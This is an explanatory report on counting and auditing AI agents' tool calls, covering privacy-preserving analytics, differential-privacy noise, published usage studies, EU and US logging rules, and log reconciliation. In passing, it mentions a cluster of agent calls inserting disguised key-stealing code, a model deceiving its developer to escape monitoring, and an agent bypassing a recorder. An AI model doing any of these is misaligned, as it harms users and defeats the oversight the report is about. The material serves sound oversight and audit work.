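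2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each short answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts them into groups. It picks a number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Aggregation minimums.** Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second test matters because one busy customer could produce thousands of similar conversations.
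4. **Summary.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. Its instructions also forbid private details.
5. **Privacy check.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still seems to contain private information.

Clio then groups the clusters into broader subjects, so an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands of narrower ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost Anthropic an estimated $49 at 2024 prices.

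To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known subjects. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%. People who checked clusters of real conversations found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

These results show that Clio is good at identifying what people talk about, but not that it can reliably count consequences. According to Anthropic's appendix, the original tests covered only the subjects of conversations, not judgements about how the model behaved. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or shrink even when the data hasn't changed. The descriptions can also make minor problems sound serious, for example by calling legal guidance "uncredentialed legal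 advice". Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each category contains. The invented company could count its 1,900 deletions with its own categories and use a tool like Clio to find out what sort of work led to them.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, because most of it depends on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats and found that Clio's privacy layers could still leak private details, and that the model checking for privacy missed the leaks. Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London examine clusters it was about to publish, and in two weeks they could not identify any user. *CLIOPATRA* argues that this audit assumed too weak an attacker.

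### What aggregation minimums remove

When Anthropic announced Clio, it explained that a rare subject might be specific to one person. The minimums protect such people by hiding rare subjects, which also hides rare risks. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find a single case of extreme misuse or prove that something never happens. Anthropic notes that its later study of agents' tool calls also leaves out tasks performed by only a few customers.

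The minimum affects what the invented company can publish. Annamalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT published only results that combined at least 100 users. Under that rule, the company would have to leave payments out of a public report, because only 60 customers had any. With a minimum of 20 customers, it could publish the total. But if those customers were split evenly among four regions, it couldn't publish the regional figures, because each would cover only 15 customers. It could publish its 900,000 reads under either rule.

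Leaving out a number doesn't always hide it. If the company prints the total of 1,000,000 and the other four categories, anyone can subtract to find that there were 100 payments. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic accepts this risk unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. A more cautious publisher would also leave out a second number, even though its category was large enough to print.

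Researchers at Imperial College linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This identified nobody, but Anthropic still plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better and remove more of the rare activities.

### Adding noise to the counts

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The idea is to add enough random noise to a result that nobody can tell whether any one person's data went into it. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google system modelled on Clio, use the following definition. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any possible set of results E,

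Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and can be zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

The company should treat everything one customer's agents did in the month as a single "record", because protecting each call separately would give little protection to a customer whose agents made 40 calls. The company therefore has to limit how much each customer can affect the report. If it counts at most 50 calls per customer across all five categories, adding or removing one customer can change the counts by no more than 50 in total.

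The usual way to protect such counts is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of noise z is

f(z) = (1 / 2b) × e^(−|z| / b)

where b is the scale. The company sets b to the largest possible change divided by ε, which is 50 ÷ 1 = 50. If a customer leaves and a count falls by 50, the noise needed to produce the same published number shifts by 50, and its density changes by a factor of at most e^(50/50) = e. This is exactly what the definition allows.

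The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b, or about 71 calls. It is the same for every category, so it affects small categories proportionally more than large ones.

| Category | True count | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 900,000 | 0.008% |
| Reversible writes | 92,000 | 0.08% |
| Messages | 6,000 | 1.2% |
| Permanent deletions | 1,900 | 3.7% |
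| Payments | 100 | 71% |

The noise makes the count of payments too inaccurate to use, though it makes no practical difference to the count of reads. In 95% of months the published number of payments would be between −50 and 250, and in about one month in 15 it would be negative. The directors also couldn't rely on it to notice a change from one month to the next. Both months' counts have noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is 100. If payments doubled from 100 to 200, the increase would be no larger than a typical random fluctuation.

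The amount of money is even harder to protect. The company would have to limit each customer's contribution in dollars, and a limit high enough to include the $120,000 payment would add noise with a standard deviation of about $170,000 to a total of $250,000. A limit of $5,000 would reduce the standard deviation to about $7,100, but it would count the largest payment, which the directors most need to know about, as only $5,000. The published total would then be at least $115,000 too low.

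Urania adds noise of this kind to a process like Clio's. It finds cluster centres with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any that seem too small. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations. Its summaries can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it works only from data that is already safe to publish. *DP-SPIN*, described in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), similarly gives its writing model only labels and noisy amounts.

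Urania skips small clusters, which makes rare actions even harder to report accurately. Suppose the true number of payments was 100 each month, and the company dropped any category whose noisy count was below 150. It would publish a count of payments in fewer than one month in five, and every published count would be at least 150.

The approach is usable for common activities. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied Urania to conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to make or edit images. But Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania loses considerable detail and protects single conversations, not everything one person has written. With ε = 1 per conversation, the factor of 2.7 grows to about 22,000 for someone with ten conversations.

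### Recovering the rare categories

Both methods remove most from the categories that a risk report needs most, and each way of getting them back has a price.

The simplest improvement is to give payments their own limit, since a customer might have 50 calls but is unlikely to have 50 payments. The company could count at most three payments per customer and split its ε into 0.5 for payments and 0.5 for everything else. The scale of the noise for payments is then 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, and the standard deviation falls from 71 to about 8.5. However, the report leaves out any payments after a customer's third, and the noise in the other categories doubles. This matters little for reads, but the noise in permanent deletions rises from 3.7% of the count to 7.4%. The company must also choose the limits before it looks at the month's data, because limits that depend on the data can reveal something about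 it.

Reporting over a longer period helps both methods. By the end of a quarter, more than 60 customers will probably have had a payment, perhaps enough to pass a minimum of 100. In a year, the company would make about 1,200 payments, and noise with a standard deviation of 71 would be only 6% of that. The noise stays this small only if the limit on each customer remains 50 for the whole year. If the company raises the limit to 600 to allow for twelve months of calls, the noise also grows twelvefold and is again 71% of the count. A yearly limit of 50 is reasonable for payments but would discard most of the reads, so the company should count payments separately. With yearly reports, a problem that starts in January might not appear in a public report until the following year.

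Combining categories is simpler. The company could publish a single figure of 8,000 irreversible calls, with noise of less than 1%. But payments could double without anyone noticing, because the figure would rise only to 8,100. Grouping regions or types of customer hides less, because it keeps payments visible and loses some detail about where they happened.

A larger ε reduces the noise. With ε = 5 and the original limit of 50 calls, the standard deviation is about 14, and the count of payments becomes fairly informative. But the guarantee is much weaker, because one customer's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of 148.

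The remaining option is to publish less and give a few people access to more detail. For example, when Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimums and the privacy check, keeps results traceable to individual accounts, and restricts access to a few authorised staff. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave three outside research groups only aggregate results, after its staff had reviewed every cluster by hand. It found the process slow and resource-intensive, and misleading categories were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind them.

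The company could publish noisy or combined figures and give an independent auditor the exact report and the log entries for all 100 payments. The auditor could then confirm that the $120,000 went to the right account without the public learning whose money it was. This preserves the detail, but the company has to pay the auditor and share some customers' private data with one more organisation. Everyone else has to trust the auditor's account of the exact figures.

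## What published counts have found

Few organisations publish counts of what agents do, and their counts measure different things. Two large studies came out in early 2026. Anthropic's, in February, counted real calls, and Stein's, in March, counted published tools and their downloads. Several companies and research groups have since published their own figures.

### A million calls, labelled by a model

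Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 on its public API, which thousands of other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. For each call, Claude read the operator's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point, then judged what kind of work the call belonged to, how complex the task was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. It could also answer that it couldn't tell.

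| What Claude found | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for approval | 80% |
| Apparent human involvement of some kind | 73% |
| An apparently irreversible action | 0.8% |
| Software engineering work | Nearly 50% |

The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. In a sample this large, chance would rarely move the figure by more than 0.02 percentage points, but labelling errors could move it much further. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would be about half of the 8,000. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but its staff could not read the sampled calls themselves for privacy reasons. The main text of Anthropic's study gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action and leaves the precise definition to an appendix.

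Errors could push the figure either way. Tests on dummy systems probably inflate it, while deletions hidden inside scripts would lower it.

Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

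These percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked a set of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments receives text from people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, and expects that people directly oversaw at most 80% of the calls. However, the estimates don't count human review that took place after a call.

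The headline figures also leave out how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved. The 73% figure for all calls may not apply to them, because about 270,000 of the sampled calls had no apparent human involvement, and those could include anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 irreversible calls. Claude labelled every call for both reversibility and human involvement, so Anthropic could work out this number, which would be more useful for judging oversight than either total.

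### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of defining each level, so that the scores could reflect risks nobody had thought to list. It then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

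| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys, disguised as an ordinary feature | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

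Retrieving medical records scored twice as high for risk as trading cryptocurrency, even though reading records changes nothing and a trade is hard to undo. The risk score therefore can't replace a count of irreversible actions. Anthropic uses the scores to compare calls with each other and puts little weight on any single value.

The group at the top of the table may contain no real thefts, because Claude's labels don't separate security evaluations from real use.

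Most groups had low risk scores, while autonomy varied widely. Few groups combined high risk with high autonomy, but Anthropic expects more to do so as agents spread beyond software. At the time of the study, no field other than software made up more than a few percent of calls.

### How people supervised Claude Code

In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, supervision changed with experience. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

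Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step in advance and start watching for trouble instead. This is plausible, because someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges other possible causes. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so some of the change may just reflect people switching off a default they disliked. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction.

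The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of these pauses had little to do with dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), and less often to ask for approval before acting (11%). Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

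These habits may already have changed. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and gives average use of Claude Code as 20 hours a week. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so the share of sessions without manual approval no longer shows how many users chose to work that way.

### Counting the tools on offer

Stein had no access to anyone's tool calls, so the study used public information. It started with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, projects that nobody had starred and entries that weren't servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action.

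Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the sites where programmers usually get JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data, and these had 42,498 tools.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools, which can change things, accounted for most downloads, although they were a minority of published tools. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The institute's blog post on Stein's study gives the starting figure as 24%, without explaining the difference. Downloads totalled only about 80,000 a month in early 2025, compared with 14 million a year later, so small changes in the data could easily have moved the starting figure.

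Tools for controlling browsers and whole computers drove much of the rise. General-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads involved tools that can act. This trend is harder to interpret because an agent with a browser tool can submit forms and buy things but may spend nearly all its time reading pages.

Thirteen servers accounted for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, and another 13 accounted for 42.9% on PyPI. Stein acknowledges that one wrong label on a very popular server could therefore noticeably shift the totals. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so the trend reflects changes in which servers people downloaded and misses any tools that servers added or removed.

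The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of published tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the figures give little reason to think that developers were turning towards payments in particular. The increase still matters to the Bank of England, which worked with the institute on the monitoring, because regulators care how many such servers exist.

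### How well people agreed with the labels

Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning checked the labels. Each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| How independently a server can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
| General or narrow purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

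Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, measures how much several people agree beyond what chance would produce. The payment label has the highest raw agreement in the table but a much lower kappa than the first label. This is probably because only about 8% of the servers could make payments, so anyone who answered "no payments" every time would be right about most of them.

The payment label sorts servers into five levels: no payment function, displaying payment information, creating a payment request or link, paying through a company such as Stripe, and directly controlling a payment, such as by sending cryptocurrency. Confusing the last two levels would hardly affect the count of 1,578, but mistaking a server that shows invoices for one that pays them would inflate it.

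### A download is not a call

Download counts measure how often computers fetch a copy of a server, not how often agents call it. A company that downloads a server once and keeps its own copy adds one download, however heavily its agents use it, while a developer whose automatic tests start on a fresh machine every night may add 30 a month. Servers that run on their owners' computers and that agents reach over the internet may need no download. Stein therefore uses downloads only to compare tools and follow trends, and warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

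Download sites also count whole servers, not individual tools, so Stein assumed that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. Suppose an email server has four tools, for searching, reading, sending and deleting. One installation counts as four uses, and sending and deleting are actions, so the action share is 50%. If the agent then searches or reads 990 times and sends 10 emails, the real share is 1%. The assumption also gives more weight to servers with many tools, because a server with 40 tools counts ten times as much per installation as this one.

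For these reasons, the 65% can't be read as a share of calls. A blog post by the vendor AgentLair (2026) made this mistake when it cited the rise from 27% to 65% and concluded that most tool calls now change something outside the agent. Even a list of the servers that a project has connected wouldn't give the share of calls. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset that links MCP servers to the software projects whose settings mention them, advises researchers to keep these connections separate from actual use.

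### Guessing the stakes from the job

Stein rated each tool's stakes by the occupation it supports. To link tools to occupations, a model placed each tool in one of 12 broad areas of work, then in a narrower group within that area, and then matched it to one of 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, each of which belongs to one or more occupations. The occupations' scores come from a survey that asks workers how much their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or money.

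Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field. Stein also found a few high-stakes servers elsewhere, for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

Each step in this chain can go wrong. People agreed with the model on the broad area for 74% of tools. The stakes score depends on narrower matches, which were less reliable, and two AI models agreed on fewer than 70% of them. Even a correct match can mislead, because tools in high-stakes occupations usually handle the less serious parts of the job. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Stein calls the scores' absolute values meaningless and uses them only to compare occupations.

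The rise from 27% to 65% that Stein found was a shift to action tools, most of them for medium-stakes work. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) incorrectly cites it as a shift to "high-stakes action tools".

### Counts from companies' own servers

A company that runs a tool server can count calls directly. Atlassian, which makes the Jira task tracker and the Confluence document system, reports that its MCP server receives more than five million calls every working day and that nearly a third of them are writes, which would be around 1.6 million writes a day. Because Atlassian hosts the server, these calls don't necessarily add to download counts like Stein's.

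The figure comes from a promotional post that doesn't explain the method or the period covered. Atlassian uses "writes" to mean agents creating structured data, such as adding tasks, updating their status and recording decisions. Most of these writes are probably reversible, since a user can change a status back in seconds. They also aren't limited to programming, since 44% of the server's users are outside software teams.

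*Agents leave receipts. We read 1.46 million of them*, by Aghajani, Melvær and Requena, counts calls to the MCP server of Sanity, whose software stores and publishes website content. The monthly number grew from 7,400 to 521,000 over the period counted, September 2025 to April 2026. The paper reports that 91% of the activity was querying, editing and publishing, 3% was moving content from other systems and 2% was translation. These categories describe the work well but don't separate actions by their consequences. The 91% includes both looking up an article, which changes nothing, and publishing one, which makes it public.

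Roughly 1,000 people, or 8% of Sanity's 12,300 users, accounted for 68% of the activity. If a handful of them started publishing in bulk, the mix of calls could change even if most customers did nothing differently.

### Larger collections of tools

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, covers a larger collection than Stein's, with 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories, collected in May 2026. Cohere wanted to know which jobs developers were building tools to automate. It compared each tool with the closest task in O\*NET and used a model to assess whether the tool could carry out the whole task. By this measure, only 2.6% could, and 419 of 923 occupations had no such tools.

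Cohere deliberately left out tools that handle one step of a process that a person still coordinates, so the 2.6% figure doesn't measure how many tools have serious consequences. A tool that only sends a payment could fail the test because paying an invoice also involves checking it, while a tool that generates pictures could pass.

Cohere argues that 2.6% is a minimum because the count leaves out private company tools, which probably include many that automate office work. That may be right, but the missing tools would add to the total as well as to the matches, so they would raise the percentage only if they matched more often than the public ones. The model may also have accepted some tools that can't do the whole task.

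In October, Tang, Chen and Xiao published an even larger collection in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). They extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces. They found that 85% of the tools served fields other than software development, whereas Stein had found that 67% of tools were in software and IT.

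The two studies sampled different servers, but their different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Stein's category covers designing, running and maintaining any kind of IT system, and includes groups of search and security tools. Tang and colleagues used their own classification, based on what each tool does. A web search tool could easily count as IT in the first study and as something else in the second. Both studies count each tool once, however often agents call it, even if they never do, so neither contradicts Anthropic's finding that nearly half of calls were for software engineering.

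### Counts from tests

Researchers can publish every call from recorded tests, which is an advantage over real use. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) counted calls in 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 22% of the calls had external effects. But it identified these effects by words such as "pay", "send", "update" and "create", so the 22% includes changes that would be easy to undo. Test designers also choose tasks that require an agent to act, so the share in ordinary use could be very different.

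The mix of reads and writes can also change greatly within a single task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divided test runs into quarters and found that, in several sets of data-analysis and programming runs, reading and searching made up 60–80% of calls in the first quarter and almost none in the last. Some of this change may come from the labels, because the study counted every command-line call as a write, including `ls`, which only lists files. Even so, an operator that samples only the start of each session would probably report too few writes.

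### Why 0.8%, a third and 65% can all be right

The published percentages differ in what they count and in which part of it they pick out.

| Source | What it counts | What it picks out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Calls by many companies' agents | Apparently irreversible actions | 0.8% |
| Atlassian | Calls to its own server | Writes of any kind | Nearly a third |
| Stein | Downloads, as if each installation used every tool once | Tools that can change something | 65% |
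| Stein | Published tools | Tools that can change something | 36% |
| Aghajani and colleagues | Calls to Sanity's server | Querying, editing and publishing | 91% |
| Cohere | Tools in public directories | Tools that can do a whole work task | 2.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Tools found in source code | Tools for fields other than software development | 85% |
| *The Irreversibility Budget* | Calls in tests | Actions whose names suggest an external effect | 22% |

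One company can correctly report percentages as far apart as these for a single month. Suppose the invented company's agents have 20 tools, and 13 of them (65%) can change something. Of the agents' 1,000,000 calls that month, 100,000 (10%) wrote, sent, deleted or paid something, and only 8,000 (0.8% of all calls) did something irreversible. The percentages differ because agents call the action tools less often than the others and can undo most of what they change.

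Changes make up 10% of the company's calls, well below Atlassian's third, but the two sets of agents could be making the same changes. If the company's agents needed 200,000 reads instead of 900,000, the same changes would make up a third of all calls, and irreversible actions would make up 2.7%.

Anthropic's and Atlassian's figures are the closest to being comparable, because both are shares of real calls. Much of Anthropic's sample is programming, where agents constantly edit files and developers usually keep earlier versions, so a large share of calls could easily be writes while very few are irreversible. For a direct comparison, Atlassian would have to publish how many of its writes a customer can't undo.

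## Auditing the log and the report

Readers of Anthropic's and Atlassian's figures can't see the calls, so they have to trust each company's count. An auditor with access to an operator's log can check the log and then the report the operator built from it. To do this, the auditor needs criteria for what the records should contain. Laws and standards supply few so far, so most have to come from the operator's own definitions and rules.

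### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed record-keeping duties only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. An agent that pays invoices would normally fall outside both groups, even if it could empty the company's bank account, because the Act classifies systems by their purpose and not by what each action does.

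The Act divides the duties between a *deployer*, which uses the system as an operator does, and a *provider*, which puts the system on the market. The provider may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, an auditor can ask whether the log serves those three purposes, but can't cite a rule in the article that requires each entry to include an amount or an approval.

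*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so a deployer doesn't have to obtain the tool server's records. Six months can be too short. If a customer discovers in December that an agent deleted a file in March, the log may already be gone.

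Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, following a written plan to collect and review experience from its use and find out whether anything needs correcting. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the analysis should, where relevant, include how the system interacts with other software, which for an agent would include its tools. The Commission originally had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

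The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system probably caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for such a disruption. Providers may send an incomplete report first. Until they have told the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. For an agent, that could rule out quickly replacing the model or rewriting its instructions.

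The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But each report covers one incident, and Article 73 doesn't require totals of ordinary actions for comparison. A regulator could learn that an agent made three disastrous deletions but not whether it made a thousand deletions in total or a million.

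The July amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The amendment doesn't give Articles 72 and 73 new dates, but both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed. The two articles will therefore probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. Most systems already on the market at the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act doesn't settle whether giving an agent a new model would count.

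Technical standards may eventually specify some of the details. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, describes two draft standards, EN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970. Under ISO/IEC 24970, logs would cover routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with details such as retries and escalations. The draft doesn't impose a fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and define "deletion" differently.

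Even a perfect log of tool calls may not be enough where people and AI share the work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who does what, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture. In the invoice example, the log can show that the finance director approved €4,200, but not whether the director or the clerk was supposed to check the account number. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends more specific evidence that auditors can look for: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

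### State laws, AIUC-1 and NIST

Three US states have laws on the developers of the most powerful AI models. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

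Few agent errors would meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. If the invented company's agent had sent its $120,000 payment to a fraudster, SB 53 would not have required a report.

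New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same definitions and requirements as California's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois adds an independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if life is at risk, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

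The annual audits begin in 2028 for large developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the main conditions, including that auditors must have expertise in the safety of such models and no financial conflicts. Auditors must also evaluate whether the developer substantially complies with the law and assess its internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the audit covers the developer's compliance with the rules on its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks.

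SB 53 doesn't require a record of each action an agent takes, and none of these lawyers' summaries mentions such a requirement in the other two laws. All three laws apply to companies that develop models, but the operator usually holds the fullest record of what an agent did.

AIUC-1, a private standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, comes closer to what an auditor of agents needs, though arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is one small company's commercial initiative. A copy from April 2026, in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, makes logging mandatory and calls for enough detail to investigate incidents and explain the system's behaviour. Protection against tampering and undetected gaps in the log is only "supplemental", something a company "may include".

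Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that the AIUC-1 standard now requires tamper-evident logging. The April text of the standard doesn't support this, though AIUC may have changed it since. The standard accepts screenshots as typical evidence. A screenshot of the settings can show that logging was on when someone took it, but not that the log contains every payment.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026, it asked how to monitor deployed agents, what legal or privacy obstacles existed, and how much progress people had made in undoing agents' unwanted actions. It planned to use the answers to inform voluntary guidelines. In February, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it promised guidelines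 "in the months ahead". Neither document sets logging requirements that an auditor could apply.

### Checking that the payments are all there

The auditor should check completeness first, because examining the entries in a log can't reveal an action that has no entry. The best method is *reconciliation*, matching the log against a record that someone else made independently.

To check the invented company's June payments, the auditor asks the payment processor for a list of every payment made with the agent's credential. The list should come straight from the processor, since the company could edit a copy. The auditor then matches each payment to the log by its outside reference number and compares the amount, payee and date.

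Suppose the processor lists 103 payments, and 100 of them match the 100 completed payments in the log. The other three are for $900, $2,600 and $9,500. The $900 payment may be the one that timed out in June, which the report listed as unresolved. If so, the log already contains the attempt, and the company can now correct its result. For the other two, the agent may have bypassed the recorder, an employee may have borrowed the agent's credential, or a thief may have stolen it. The auditor can't tell which from the two lists alone, and has to check the processor's access records and talk to staff.

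The auditor also has to match the lists in the other direction, from the log to the processor's records. If the log marks a payment as successful but the processor has no record that it settled, the recorder captured the attempt but the log has the wrong result. Checking each payment's status again fixes this fault, but an unrecorded payment requires closing the route around the recorder.

Comparing totals isn't enough, because opposite faults can cancel out. If the log is missing one payment the agent made but includes another that never settled, the log and the payment processor's list could both show 100 payments. Dates can also cause false alarms, since a payment made on the evening of 30 June may appear in the processor's July list.

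A list of payments made with the agent's credential omits any that the agent made through another login, such as a clerk's. The auditor should therefore get the full bank statement and have the company identify whether an agent, a person or other software made each outgoing payment.

Payments are the easiest category to reconcile. For many other actions, no outside record exists.

| Action | Outside record | Main gap |
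|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank's or processor's list | Payments through another login |
| Email | Mail company's delivery log | Messages sent by other means, such as calendar invitations |
| Write or deletion in another company's service | That company's activity log | The service may not log every action or keep the log for long |
| Write or deletion on the operator's own machines | None | The operator controls the backups and database logs |
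| Read in another company's service | That company's access log | Many services log changes but not reads |
| Read on the operator's own machines | None | A read changes nothing that anyone could find later |
| Refused call or internal approval | Usually none | It never leaves the operator's systems |

The operator's own database logs are still useful. If the recorder and the database run separately, a mistake in one probably won't appear in the other. The logs offer much less protection against an operator who wants to hide something, because the operator can change both.

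### Planting test actions

Where no outside record exists, the auditor can have the agent carry out known actions and then look for them in the log. The auditor might put a dummy customer in the database and ask the agent to open the record, or ask it to delete a worthless file. To test the payment route, the auditor can have the agent pay $1 to an account the auditor controls. The test should also include a forbidden action, such as a payment over the limit without approval, because the log should contain refusals too.

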